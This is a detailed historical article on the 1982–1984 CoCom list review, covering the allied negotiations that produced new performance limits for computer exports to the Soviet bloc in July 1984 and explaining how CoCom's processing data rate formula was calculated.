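# The 1982–1984 CoCom list review and its performance limits for computers

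## CoCom and its computer rules before 1982

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal Cold War body in Paris through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed which goods their firms should not sell to communist countries. Computers made up more than half the value of the special sales it approved in the mid-1970s. From 1982 to 1984 the members renegotiated their list of controlled goods. In July 1984 they agreed on new performance limits for computers, replacing those from 1976, and on their first joint rules for software.

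### A committee without a treaty

American, British and French officials conceived CoCom after the Second World War. From 1948 Washington brought in other West European governments, several of which doubted that the embargo was legal. The talks were secret, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that the founders ever put their agreement in writing. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, bringing the membership to fifteen, the same number as in 1984. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the same products, did not join but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

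No treaty bound CoCom's members, and the committee could not penalize them. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member government could block a sale or a change to the list. In the early years, American aid gave members some incentive to comply. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid in 1949, when its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to stop aid to governments that shipped restricted goods, but Washington never carried out the threat. Aid then fell while trade with the East grew, and by 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that any leverage that had existed was gone. The allies still stayed in CoCom. Officials in Bonn and Paris told the agency that they accepted controls on arms without question but disputed controls on civilian technology.

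*Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, Kempe and Lachica's Wall Street Journal report of 17 July 1984, described CoCom's offices as cramped rooms in a US Embassy annex at 58 Rue la Boétie, with no plaque outside and no entry in the Paris telephone directory. CoCom ran on half a million dollars a year and received its first photocopier, a gift from the Pentagon, in 1983. Secrecy was partly a condition of membership, since publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw, either under domestic pressure or because the controls conflicted with their own laws. But some members published national lists almost identical to CoCom's, and the American list marked which controls were multilateral, so a patient reader could work out most of what CoCom controlled.

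CoCom's decisions took effect only through national law. For the United States, the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* names two main statutes: the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 for weapons and the Export Administration Act of 1979 for commercial goods of military value. In Hong Kong, then a British colony, the *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* made anyone who exported a listed article without a licence from 1983 liable to a fine of 500,000 Hong Kong dollars and two years in prison.

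Some governments enforced these laws more vigorously than others. A draft American study of export violations, preserved in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), reported illegal activity in Western Europe in nearly eighty per cent of its cases. Most cases involved electronics, chiefly computers, semiconductors and the equipment for making them. In the typical case, the goods were exported under a valid American licence and illegally diverted after they reached Europe.

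### The lists and how members revised them

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The third, the Industrial List, covered civilian goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and electronic computers (item 1565).

The Carter administration described the tests for listing in a report to Congress, printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978). An item qualified if its principal peacetime use was to develop, produce or use arms, if a buyer could extract militarily significant technology from it, or if it had military significance and the communist countries were short of it. The last two tests leave much to judgement, and computers could plausibly meet either.

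Every three or four years the members renegotiated the list in a list review. Governments submitted proposals four months before the review opened and counterproposals about 45 days before. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and the agreed changes took effect 60 days after the review ended. A proposal to decontrol a product that had been in commercial use in the West for five years succeeded automatically unless a member filed a counterproposal. The list had shrunk from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, and it stood at 149 in March 1976. By then members mostly used reviews to rewrite technical descriptions to keep up with the products.

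CoCom members disagreed about computers from early on. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) describes a December 1959 argument over rival American and British definitions. The American delegate told the committee that his country had built more than 4,000 digital computers, about two-thirds of them by value in military use, while the Soviet Union had built only 400. He inferred that the Soviet machines must also be mainly military, since the Soviet Union faced similar military problems and lagged in civilian computing. The British delegate would not accept a text that embargoed business computers, and the French delegate asked why the committee should embargo equipment less advanced than what the Soviets already had.

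The West German delegate wanted a definition that licensing officials could apply at once, without interpretation, and suggested basing it on "operating speed". The committee adjourned and kept a definition it recognised as unsatisfactory. By the 1970s, speed had become the main criterion.

### Selling a listed computer

Items on the list could still be sold by three routes, all of which the 1984 rules would use. Under national discretion, a government licensed the sale itself and reported it to CoCom afterwards. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a press report on the 1984 rules, describes monthly reports with no prior review by the other members. Under favourable consideration, CoCom reviewed the sale in advance, within a set time and with a presumption of approval. Under a general exception, every member had to consent to the sale.

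Delegates met once a week to consider exception requests. They mainly considered whether the buyer might divert the goods to a significant military use. The rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions if a government needed longer. Some of the sales were small. The US Department of State's *German Computer System to USSR* (1973), a cable from Paris, reports a West German request to send a $60,000 Hewlett-Packard system to a polymer research institute in Riga, which wanted it to collect experimental data. The request went through an urgency procedure because the buyer's funds would lapse at the end of the month.

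Each request also circulated among government agencies in Washington. The Commerce Department drafted the US Department of State's *Cyber 72 Computer to Poland* (1975), a cable about another item 1565 case, and its circulation list included the Defense Department, the Treasury, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

The Office of Technology Assessment printed these counts of exception requests for goods of all kinds:

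| Year | Requests | Approved | Disapproved | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

The figures for the value of approved exceptions separate computers from other goods, but the counts do not. According to the administration's report to the House Committee on International Relations, approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The total for all goods in 1977 was $214 million, which would put the computer share at nearly four-fifths, although the same report gives it as 63 per cent. On either figure, computers made up most of the value. All approved exceptions together were less than one per cent of the members' exports to the controlled countries.

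The approval rate makes CoCom look more permissive than it was. Exporters revised many requests during the review to meet objections, and the hardest cases often never reached the committee, because governments settled them privately at a higher level or decided they did not need to ask. A government could also go ahead despite a refusal by declaring a national interest exception. A State Department official said this had happened about twelve times in thirty years.

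The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. It was also the heaviest user of the system, with 358 of that year's 836 approvals, partly because American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers. This led its allies to suspect that it was holding up competitors' sales while pushing its own through, and slow American decisions added to the suspicion. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1979 that the allies were unhappy with the pace of American decisions and with what they saw as an inflexible position on what to control.

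Europeans often cited the case of a computer for the Soviet news agency TASS. President Carter refused the American manufacturer Sperry-Univac a licence for it in July 1978 and reversed his decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. That outcome does not fit well with the allies' charge of commercial cunning. It fits better with their other explanation, that the American licensing process was cumbersome.

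### The 1976 computer rules

The 1976 rules set their main limit at a processing data rate (PDR) of 32 million bits per second. PDR was CoCom's measure of computer speed, based on the length of a machine's instructions and operands and the time it needed to execute them. Two years earlier, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), President Nixon had raised the limit for a simplified approval procedure from 8 to 32 million bits per second and ordered officials to prepare a position for CoCom's coming review. Faster machines would need case-by-case review and a demonstrably peaceful use. Know-how and factories for making computers stayed restricted regardless of the computers' speed.

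An attachment to the memorandum, in the Intelligence Community Staff file, describes how Washington wanted the ceiling to work. A computer below it would receive automatic approval 28 days after submission to CoCom, on three conditions. The exporting government would have to vouch for the buyer and the use. The buyer would have to sign a statement of peaceful use and grant access to the computer room. The seller would have to visit the machine every month, or every quarter for a slower one, and report that it was still there and doing the approved work.

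Besides limiting speed, the plan proposed capping internal memory at 4.72 million bits (about 590,000 bytes), magnetic tape drives at twelve, and links to remote terminals at 9,600 bits per second. If a communist country built Western disk or tape units into its own computers, the finished system could not exceed 8 million bits per second.

Hong Kong's schedule of controlled goods, which used CoCom's item numbers, shows roughly how such rules read in full. An early version is undated but probably comes from 1979, because it appears near the Hong Kong government's *Import and Export (Amendment) Ordinance 1979* (1979) in the colony's legislation, and further amendments to the regulations followed in 1982 and 1983. If so, its wording reflects either the 1976 list or the one before it.

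The schedule singled out digital computers that had any one of a long list of features. One was circuitry for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific calculation needs. Another was a combined rate above 10.8 million bits per second for the computer's buses, the sets of lines that carry data between its parts. Memory above 0.6 million bits was also enough, as was a single tape drive that stored more than 800 bits per inch of each track or ran faster than 75 inches per second. A computer with a slow processor could therefore meet the criteria because of its tape drive alone. At those two limits, a nine-track drive delivers 0.54 million bits per second (800 × 75 × 9).

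A separate clause covered nearly everything else. It applied to any other programmable digital computer that could store more than 512 characters or had an internal memory of more than 2,048 bits (256 bytes).

### Machines the rules did not foresee

This wording suited a market in which computers were few and expensive. The largest machines in ordinary commercial use were mainframes, which served a whole organisation from a central computer room. Minicomputers were smaller and cheaper, so a laboratory or a single department could run its own. Superminis were powerful 32-bit minicomputers of the early 1980s. *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, a press report on the 1984 agreement, gives the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX 11/782 as an example.

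Personal computers served one user at a time, and buyers classed them by the number of bits their processors handled at once. Most home and small-office machines, including the Apple II, were 8-bit. A 16-bit model, such as IBM's Personal Computer of 1981, worked on larger units of data and could usually address more memory. The most advanced models generally available to Western customers in 1984 were 32-bit.

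The 1976 rules came before the mass market for personal computers. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, and Lewis (1984), in *Allies Curb Computers for Soviet*, a New York Times report of 17 July 1984, singled out personal computers as the field in which the old list was most out of date. The smallest Apple II had 4 kilobytes of memory, sixteen times the threshold in the catch-all clause of the Hong Kong wording, so a hobbyist's machine needed a strategic export licence. An office computer with 128 kilobytes also passed the 0.6-million-bit threshold for the more serious class. The safeguards were just as outdated, because a seller could inspect a mainframe every month, but hardly thousands of desktop machines that a buyer could carry out of the building.

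The exceptions procedure no longer offered the most important customers a way around these defects. In 1977 Poland had received the most approved exceptions of any country (210), and the Soviet Union the most by value ($78 million). After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and the suppression of the Polish trade union Solidarity, CoCom's members informally agreed to stop seeking exceptions for either country, and Lewis reported that the halt was still in force in July 1984. What the two countries could lawfully buy from CoCom members now depended on the limits in the list itself.

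## How fifteen governments reached the July 1984 agreement

A CoCom list review usually lasted about ten months. The one that replaced the 1976 computer rules opened in the autumn of 1982, and the members did not agree on computers until 12 July 1984. Much of the delay arose because the United States made many wide-ranging proposals and, for most of 1983, had not decided what it wanted on computers.

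### The pipeline dispute and the opening of the review

The Reagan administration raised stricter controls with its allies at Ottawa in 1981 and then asked for a high-level meeting of CoCom, which took place in January 1982. Armstrong sent the British Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, two reports by officials that cover the talks from that point (Armstrong, 1983, *Chancellor's Papers on COCOM and Other Defence Matters*). At the January meeting the Americans proposed to widen the criteria for listing so that CoCom could control equipment with a less direct bearing on the military balance. The other members overwhelmingly rejected this, but they agreed to update the lists in the coming review and to give priority to the items that worried Washington most.

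A dispute over a Soviet natural gas pipeline to Western Europe then strained relations. In 1982 President Reagan banned the supply of American equipment for the pipeline. He also imposed sanctions on foreign firms with links to American companies that sold such equipment (Getler, *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*, Washington Post, 1984). Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982. The settlement committed Britain to participate fully in several follow-up tasks, and the list review was the most important of those in CoCom.

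British officials saw the dispute as a warning that the Americans might again impose controls of their own if CoCom frustrated them too much. The Americans might also retaliate in defence, nuclear and intelligence matters, where Britain received more from the United States than it gave. The officials advised ministers to judge each American proposal on its merits and to support the good ones vigorously instead of remaining passive. They expected France and West Germany to be negative on all the main issues, and recommended using this to keep Britain from standing alone against Washington.

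Newspapers later disagreed about how long the negotiation had lasted. Getler's figure of 22 months puts the start in mid-September 1982, which fits the British reports that date the opening to late 1982 and mention discussions that October. Lewis's figure of two and a half years puts it in January 1982, the month of the high-level meeting. A Pentagon official told Getler that negotiations on the issue had been failing for a decade. That was a loose count, since the members had agreed on the existing computer rules only eight years earlier, but attempts to revise them had failed before 1982.

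### What the first round settled

Kempe and Lachica counted 100 American requests, most of which would have strengthened the embargo. Hansard (1984), the official record of the British Parliament, records that the opposition MP Paddy Ashdown told the House of Commons on 13 April that the American proposals were said to cover some 400,000 items. That figure probably referred to individual products.

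The British reports describe how members reached the early agreements. The first American proposal on spacecraft covered every type of satellite and rocket. Britain and others asked for a definition limited to strategically important equipment, and the Americans narrowed theirs enough for Britain to accept. The American proposal on silicon for microcircuits included lower grades. Britain thought controls on those unjustified, obtained an exemption for them and agreed to the rest. The proposal on printed circuit boards alarmed British officials because such boards went into washing machines and cameras as well as advanced computers, and some British firms specialised in selling simple systems built on them to Eastern Europe. The version that members accepted covered sophisticated manufacturing machinery and high-quality board materials.

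The members also dropped a few controls in the same round. They stopped controlling lead azide, an explosive used in detonators, because the Soviet bloc could already make an equivalent. The United States proposed taking bayonets off the munitions list.

By the end of July 1983, CoCom's members had unanimously accepted new or tighter controls on silicon, circuit boards, spacecraft and a first group of ceramics. Governments were to put the controls on circuit boards, ceramics and spacecraft into national law that autumn. The Netherlands and Norway had not yet consented to controls on floating docks, the Netherlands was holding out on a further class of ceramic products, and the members had not agreed on a definition of a robot. Kempe and Lachica reported that CoCom had added silicon, circuit boards, ceramics, spacecraft, floating dry docks and some robotics technology since the early spring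 of 1984. The additions made that spring are more likely to have been the docks, the further ceramics and the robotics technology than the items already accepted in 1983.

More than half the work remained when the second round opened in September 1983, and computers were the hardest part of it.

### The computer draft that stalled

In February 1983 British officials ranked computers, together with software and telephone switching, as the most important subject on which the United States and the other members were far apart. The other members thought the United States wanted an embargo well beyond what security required. The British officials expected compromise proposals in the spring and no agreement before the autumn.

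A compromise text appeared that spring. In October, William Root told a Senate subcommittee that an informal working group had put together a composite draft and that the talks had been going reasonably well (Root 1983, *U.S./European Economic Relations*). Root had run the State Department's Office of East-West Trade, which handled CoCom, until he resigned in September.

Root (2004) explains the bargain behind the draft in a 2002 interview for the *Foreign Affairs Oral History Project*. After nearly ten years, nobody could enforce the existing limits on speed and memory size. Meanwhile, other features had emerged as grounds for control, including fault tolerance (a computer's ability to keep working when a part fails) and microprogrammability (a user's ability to alter the basic steps by which a processor carries out its instructions). Root thought the members should add these features to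 the list and raise the old limits. The negotiators put the points they could not settle in brackets, and each delegation took the text home for instructions.

The Pentagon had already turned down a similar exchange. Around 1981 Root had asked William Perry, then a senior defence official, whether the new criteria were worth higher limits on speed and memory. Perry preferred to leave the rules as they were, and Root could accept that. Two years later, Root recalled, defence officials told him they would accept neither higher limits nor a list without the new criteria. He considered this impossible to negotiate. He also told the Senate that the Defense Department had supplied none of the technical advice the State Department needed before an October meeting where it had hoped to finish.

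Root was a party to the quarrel, and his account of the Pentagon's conduct is his own, but the British report of July 1983 describes the same deadlock from outside. Substantial differences with Washington remained, and the British computer industry had told its government that it would rather keep the existing, unsatisfactory entry for computers than accept the American proposals on hardware and software. Parkinson also took the question to Thatcher, the prime minister, in a minute on computers (*COCOM List Review*).

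With Washington divided, other delegations stalled until they were sure what the American position would be, Kempe and Lachica reported. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so a concession to one American department was of little use if another could withdraw what the United States had offered in return.

### What each government wanted

By January 1984 the Pentagon was proposing that controls on personal computers begin with 16-bit models, according to *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers* (Seib and Lachica, 1984) in the Wall Street Journal. Some American officials also wanted to control the 8-bit Apple IIe. Some allies thought 16-bit machines were already too common and wanted to start with the new 32-bit generation, in which the newspaper included Apple's Macintosh.

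The military case for controls was based on computers' small size as well as their speed. Troops could take small computers with them, and American forces had used battlefield computers in Lebanon and Grenada. Officials also mentioned targeting, designing weapons and transmitting classified information. In March 1984 Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence who shaped much of American policy on CoCom, told British journalists that the United States used Apple II computers with standard software to target nuclear weapons. Ashdown quoted the remark in Parliament as evidence of how far the Americans meant to go.

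The Pentagon conceded that some machines would reach Moscow whatever CoCom decided, but argued that the West need not help the Soviet Union import tens of thousands of them, especially as American specialists thought Soviet-made machines were junk. The proposal was harder to dismiss as a commercial manoeuvre because it would have hurt American companies most, since they were further into the personal-computer market than European or Japanese ones.

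British and Japanese delegates pressed the opposite argument hardest. According to Kempe and Lachica, they said that Moscow could buy such technology at the corner store in Singapore, Hong Kong, Sweden or Austria. The trade through neutral countries was large. An article from the Austrian magazine *Profil*, translated in the American government's *West Europe Report* (JPRS, 1984), claimed that hundreds of firms in Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and Finland supplied contraband to the East. But Swedish customs officers had recently seized tons of American-made computer equipment on its way to the Soviet Union, so a large shipment ran a risk that a single machine in a suitcase did not. The allied argument was therefore strongest for small numbers of cheap computers, while the Pentagon was mainly concerned about large quantities.

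Britain had its own small computers to sell. The Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, Norman Tebbit, told the Americans that it would be counterproductive to control Acorn computers, which were on sale on almost any British high street. In the April debate the trade minister, Paul Channon, said the list should be as short and precisely targeted as collective security allowed. He agreed with Washington about computers of real strategic importance but disagreed about low-powered ones and the many goods that now contained microprocessors. Britain also opposed a general ban on exporting robotics know-how, because the government was promoting robotics as a growth industry and the industry saw Eastern Europe as an important market.

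Lewis reported that France joined Britain in resisting strict controls on modern telephone exchanges. French diplomats later claimed credit for finding the final compromise. They read CoCom agreements literally and expected the Americans to appeal to the spirit instead. This difference mattered once the text left room for argument.

West Germany's best-documented dispute in this review was over diesel engines. The Americans argued that weak engines hampered Soviet tanks and submarines, and that Moscow should not be able to buy better ones from a West German manufacturer. A German trade expert told Kempe and Lachica that his country's business community considered this overzealous. After the July agreement, Economics Minister Martin Bangemann warned that Bonn would accept no further American efforts to limit technology exports to Eastern Europe.

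**Japan** wanted freer trade than the United States did, and Root recalled that some Japanese proposals reflected what the country's firms had become able to export. Japan also cared a good deal about CoCom's secrecy, and by August 1984 it had made a secret protest to the United States about the release of CoCom information.

The Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, in an article translated by JPRS, reported that the government of the **Netherlands** often lacked the technical knowledge to judge how a proposed embargo would affect exports. It consulted industry, and the electronics company Philips took the lead on computers and telephone exchanges. Philips was cautious because it made 28 per cent of its sales in the United States and Canada and wanted no trouble with Washington. It avoided offering embargoed goods in Eastern Europe. Dutch ministers differed in tone. Frits Bolkestein, responsible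 for foreign trade, planned to object in Washington to stricter American export laws, while Wim van Eekelen, his colleague at foreign affairs, saw no need for a quarrel.

### The exchange that closed the deal

American officials had hoped for a decision on personal computers at a meeting in the spring of 1984, but did not get one. Hansard records that on 4 July Channon was still refusing to tell Parliament what Britain hoped to achieve, because this would reveal too much of its negotiating position.

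The fullest account of the last fortnight comes from an unnamed CoCom diplomat who spoke to *NRC Handelsblad* in August. He said the fifteen delegations still disagreed two weeks before the final date, but then Reagan intervened personally and the Americans reduced their demands because they wanted to avoid failure at all costs. French diplomats said the administration also did not want a conflict with Europe during the presidential election campaign.

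The story is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources in Europe who could not observe the President's decisions directly. American accounts suggest a more gradual change. Kempe and Lachica wrote that the Pentagon had softened its position over recent months with both the allies and other American departments. A US diplomat told them that the damage to the alliance had come to outweigh any benefit of hurting Moscow. An order from the White House could still have settled the last points.

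Commercial deadlines also encouraged agreement. East European countries were negotiating to buy large telephone exchanges, and a Pentagon official told Getler that CoCom had to agree on them "now or not at all". *NRC Handelsblad* reported that West European governments also hoped an agreement would persuade Washington to suspend its attempts to use the US Export Administration Act against foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Act had lapsed in October 1983, but emergency powers kept its controls in force while Congress considered a successor.

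The central exchange was simple. The United States accepted freer sales of less advanced computers, and the allies accepted joint restrictions on certain powerful small ones. A Pentagon official described it to Getler from the other end: the Europeans had wanted a higher limit for mainframes, the Americans had wanted controls on desktop machines, and each had succeeded to some extent. The accord also included the first joint software controls. The opening positions and results that Getler, Lewis, Seib and Lachica, and Kempe and Lachica reported compare as follows:

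| Subject | What Washington sought | What allies sought | Result in July 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers | A sharp cut in what firms could sell | A higher limit | Limit up from 32 to 48 million bits per second |
| Personal computers | Controls from 16-bit models upwards | For some allies, controls from 32-bit models upwards | Most 8-bit models free, some 16-bit models exportable, 32-bit models banned |
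| Telephone exchanges | Tough new restrictions | Looser terms, in Britain and France | Embargo until 1988 |
| CoCom itself | Treaty status | An informal committee | No treaty |

Washington also withdrew many of its 100 requests and at least postponed a proposal for a military subcommittee, which would have given defence officials a permanent role in CoCom. It gave up the treaty because West European delegates had warned that their parliaments would not approve an organisation that limited national control over exports. Root had given the Senate the same warning in October. He thought parliamentary debates might even lead some members to leave, and that the United States would probably not want a body with authority over its government either.

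The delegates reached agreement in Paris on Thursday 12 July, the date both Channon and the Pentagon gave, though Lewis placed it on the Friday night.

### Whether the hard opening cost Washington anything

Root charged that the United States damaged its credibility by opening with unrealistic demands that it would later have to compromise on. He thought this also weakened discipline among allies, whose compliance was voluntary. A senior defence official told Getler that the result was "a workmanlike compromise" that fully satisfied neither side but everyone could live with. Both views could be right, since an acceptable agreement may still have taken longer and damaged goodwill more than necessary.

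Root's best evidence comes from oil and gas equipment, which CoCom studied alongside the list review. In February 1983 the United States submitted about 24 proposals. In April a working group judged that roughly half, with some changes, deserved further study. In June the United States resubmitted the original proposals without addressing the allies' comments, and in July the group declined to consider them. In metallurgy, the allies had rejected a vague American scheme covering "defense priority industries" in 1980, but they accepted three new controls when the United States returned with precise definitions.

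The British reports support him on this point, and the people who wrote them had no stake in his dispute with the Pentagon. They complained that many American proposals were broadly worded and that some would deliberately embargo non-strategic goods. Britain agreed on silicon and spacecraft after the Americans narrowed their text.

His claim about discipline is weaker. In July 1983 British officials proposed nine measures to enforce export controls better, which would require up to £300,000 a year and about thirty staff. They said this was partly to show Washington that Britain took its concerns seriously and so avoid retaliation. American pressure made at least one ally more diligent, but the memory of the pipeline sanctions probably mattered more than any opening bid in CoCom.

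Root told the Senate that the talks on computers lost momentum because the Pentagon would not say what it wanted. That is a somewhat different fault from making exaggerated demands, because an unanswered draft gives the other side nothing to bargain over.

In 2002 Root went further and said that CoCom had adopted his computer compromise a year after he resigned. The July agreement is broadly consistent with this, since it raised the speed limit and added tests other than speed, such as whether a computer was ruggedised (built to withstand rougher conditions than an ordinary office). It is harder to establish whether the detailed terms were his, because the claim rests on his own recollection nearly two decades later. If he was right, the hard line kept the obsolete 1976 limits in force for about another year and gained rather little. The Pentagon could answer that it used the time to win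 controls on small computers, which Root's two recorded examples of new criteria did not obviously provide. It could also point to satisfied allies. *COCOM*, a minute from Howe, the British Foreign Secretary, to Tebbit, was headed "Successful Conclusion of List review".

### Tightening or liberalisation?

On 17 July 1984, two New York newspapers gave conflicting accounts of the accord. Lewis, in the New York Times, reported broad new controls on small computers and telephone equipment. The Wall Street Journal's summary, printed with Kempe and Lachica's article, reported more liberal standards for exporting computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

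The two reports largely agree on the details. Both said that some less advanced computers would become easier to sell and that powerful small ones would not. Lewis, who relied on Western diplomats, led with the small machines and exchanges that CoCom now restricted. The Journal's reporters in Washington relied on Reagan administration officials and focused on the 8-bit machines and mainframes that were now easier to export. Their word "liberal" fit the rules for computers better than those for software and exchanges, where CoCom was adding controls.

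Whether the accord seemed to tighten or loosen controls also depended on how the old rules were read. Lewis wrote that the accord extended an embargo on large computers to smaller models. Defence officials had similarly told Seib and Lachica that powerful personal computers could slip through the old list. But the old controls, as worded, covered much less powerful devices. Channon told Parliament in April that even a programmable pocket calculator required an export licence, although national discretion covered certain computers. Compared with that wording, the accord released millions of cheap machines, but it looked like a new embargo to sellers of advanced personal computers who had never thought of them as strategic goods.

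The Pentagon's description influenced Getler's report in the Washington Post. Getler began by saying that the allies would tighten controls on large computers, although the limit for mainframes had risen by half. A Pentagon official had told him of "a red line on the high end", which suggested an absolute ban above the limit. Commerce Department officials later denied that any such line existed, and said in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* that CoCom had explicitly rejected the idea. A computer above the limit could still go to the East as a general exception.

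By December, newspapers had more details. Schrage (1984) reported in the Washington Post article *Computer Export Rules Due* that the coming American rules would tighten controls on advanced software and ease them on simpler personal computers.

### From agreement in principle to rules in force

The July accord was only an agreement in principle. The delegates had defined the computers that firms could not sell by technical characteristics rather than by model, so officials still had to work out which machines on the market were banned. In Hansard for 20 July, Channon said he expected governments to give their formal assent in the autumn, after which he would change British law. However, every member had promised to respect the terms on telephone exchanges from 12 July.

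*U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported that a technical committee would meet in September to work out the details. One diplomat told *NRC Handelsblad* that this stage had never caused political difficulties before, but he expected "political undertones" this time because governments were already interpreting the accord differently. Perle had presented the accord at a news conference in July, and the Pentagon had released details that CoCom normally kept secret. Bolkestein thought it was enough to keep to the letter of the agreement.

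Officials in London were still discussing the text with industry at the end of the year. Hansard records meetings with the Computer Services Association on 14 November and 14 December about the software controls and how to apply them. In Washington, the Commerce Department published its rules on 31 December, and they took effect the next day. Lachica (1985) wrote in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* that the other fourteen members were adopting the same guidelines. So the accord came into force on 1 January 1985, but national rules did not all have to change that day.

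The wording of the accord made it less generous than some American exporters expected. Roger Grossel, a member of a committee that advised the Commerce Department, predicted loud complaints. He pointed to restrictions that depended on whether a user could reprogram a computer or change its purpose with new software. The 1976 rules had relied mostly on numbers, but the new ones also used terms such as "ruggedized" and "user-programmable", which the negotiators had defined in words. Dan Hoydysh of the Commerce Department gave the example of embedded computers, which are integral to other equipment. CoCom had agreed to free many of them from controls, but on one reading of the definition the concession was "an empty box", because manufacturers did not build their products that way. He expected the United States to have to go back to CoCom to agree on what the words meant.

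## How the processing data rate was calculated

The main limits in the July 1984 agreement were processing data rates, measured in millions of bits per second. An official could calculate a computer's rate without running the machine, because the manufacturer's manual gave all the lengths and times needed.

The trade publication Tech Monitor later equated 550 million bits per second with about 17 million instructions per second on a 32-bit processor, or roughly 32 bits per instruction. By that conversion, the 1984 limit of 48 million bits per second for large computers was about 1.5 million instructions per second.

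The 1988 edition of Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* gives the formulas in full. CoCom's 1984 wording may have differed in places, because the definitions had been evolving for fifteen or twenty years by the time Vivian Lawrence of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed them for the Commerce Department. Lawrence's report, *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (1989), quotes the American rules of October 1987, and the quoted passages match Hong Kong's almost word for word. The clearest difference is that only the Hong Kong text has a discount for computers with small caches, which was probably not part of the 1984 rules.

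### The fixed-point rate

Computers handle numbers in two forms. A fixed-point number keeps its point in one place, as a whole number or a sum of money does. A floating-point number stores its digits and scale separately, so it can represent very large and very small quantities. An official calculated a rate for each form, and the larger was the processor's PDR.

The fixed-point rate, Rx, was a number of bits, B, divided by a time, T:

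Rx = B / T

B = 0.85 niax + 0.15 nimx + 0.55 nox

T = 0.85 tax + 0.15 tmx

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| niax | Bits in a fixed-point addition instruction |
| nimx | Bits in a fixed-point multiplication instruction |
| nox | Bits in a fixed-point operand (a number that the instruction works on) |
| tax | Time to execute a fixed-point addition |
| tmx | Time to execute a fixed-point multiplication |

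When the times are in microseconds, the result is in millions of bits per second. If a processor had no multiplication instruction, the official used the time of the fastest available subroutine for multiplication.

The weights describe an imaginary program in which 85% of operations are additions and 15% are multiplications. The numerator is the average length of an instruction plus a little over half the length of an operand, and the denominator is the average time per operation in that program.

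The length of the instructions therefore strongly affected the result. Two processors might add and multiply 16-bit numbers at the same speed, one using 32-bit instructions and the other 24-bit instructions. Their numerators would be 40.8 and 32.8 bits, so the one with shorter instructions would get a rating one-fifth lower. It is hard to see why CoCom would have wanted this. One possible reason is that a longer instruction can hold a longer address and so reach a larger memory, but Lawrence found no written record of the reasoning behind several of the definitions and thought that officials needed one.

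### The floating-point rate

The floating-point rate, Rf, was also a number of bits divided by a time, but its formula introduced four floating-point quantities: the bits in an instruction (nif), the bits in an operand (nof), the time for an addition (taf) and the time for a multiplication (tmf). The symbol nix stands for the bits in a fixed-point instruction.

Rf = B / T

B = 0.85 nix + 0.40 nox + 0.15 (nif + nof)

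T = 0.85 tax + 0.09 taf + 0.06 tmf

Even here, 85 of every 100 operations are fixed-point additions, presumably because a scientific program also spends much of its time counting and locating data. Nine are floating-point additions and six are floating-point multiplications.

A processor could score higher on the floating-point formula than on the fixed-point one even if its floating-point arithmetic was fairly slow. For example, a machine with 32-bit instructions might add 16-bit fixed-point numbers in 0.4 microseconds and 32-bit floating-point numbers in 1 microsecond, and multiply either in 2. Its fixed-point rate would be 40.8 / 0.64, or about 64 million bits per second. Its floating-point rate would be 43.2 / 0.55, or about 79 million, which would become its PDR. The floating-point rate is higher mainly because slow multiplications make up 15 per cent of the fixed-point mix but only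 6 per cent of the floating-point one.

For a processor with no fixed-point instructions, floating-point values replaced all the fixed-point ones, and the formula simplified to (nif + 0.55 nof) / (0.94 taf + 0.06 tmf). A processor that could neither add nor multiply floating-point numbers had a floating-point rate of zero.

### Rules for lengths and times

Manuals often list many versions of the same instruction, so the rules specified which one to use. The instruction length was that of the shortest single instruction that could directly address all of main storage. If a processor needed several instructions to do the job of one, the official counted 16 bits plus the number of bits in a full address.

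For operands, the official took the shortest length that the processor supported, but never less than 16 bits for fixed-point numbers or 30 for floating-point ones. If a processor could not handle 16-bit fixed-point numbers, the official used the times of a subroutine that simulated a 16-bit operation. For simple 8-bit microprocessors with 16-bit addresses, each simulated instruction counted as 32 bits (16 + 16) and each operand as 16. The numerator was therefore 40.8 bits, the same as for the more advanced of the two processors in the fixed-point example, and only the slower times reduced the rating.

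The official used the execution time that the manufacturer certified or openly published for the fastest appropriate instruction, under favourable conditions. The instruction and one operand had to be in the "most immediate storage", which meant the cache (a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data) if the computer had one and ordinary memory if it did not. The other operand had to be in the accumulator, where the processor collects the results of its arithmetic, and the result had to stay there. If a processor fetched several instructions at once, the official averaged the times for the different positions an instruction could occupy.

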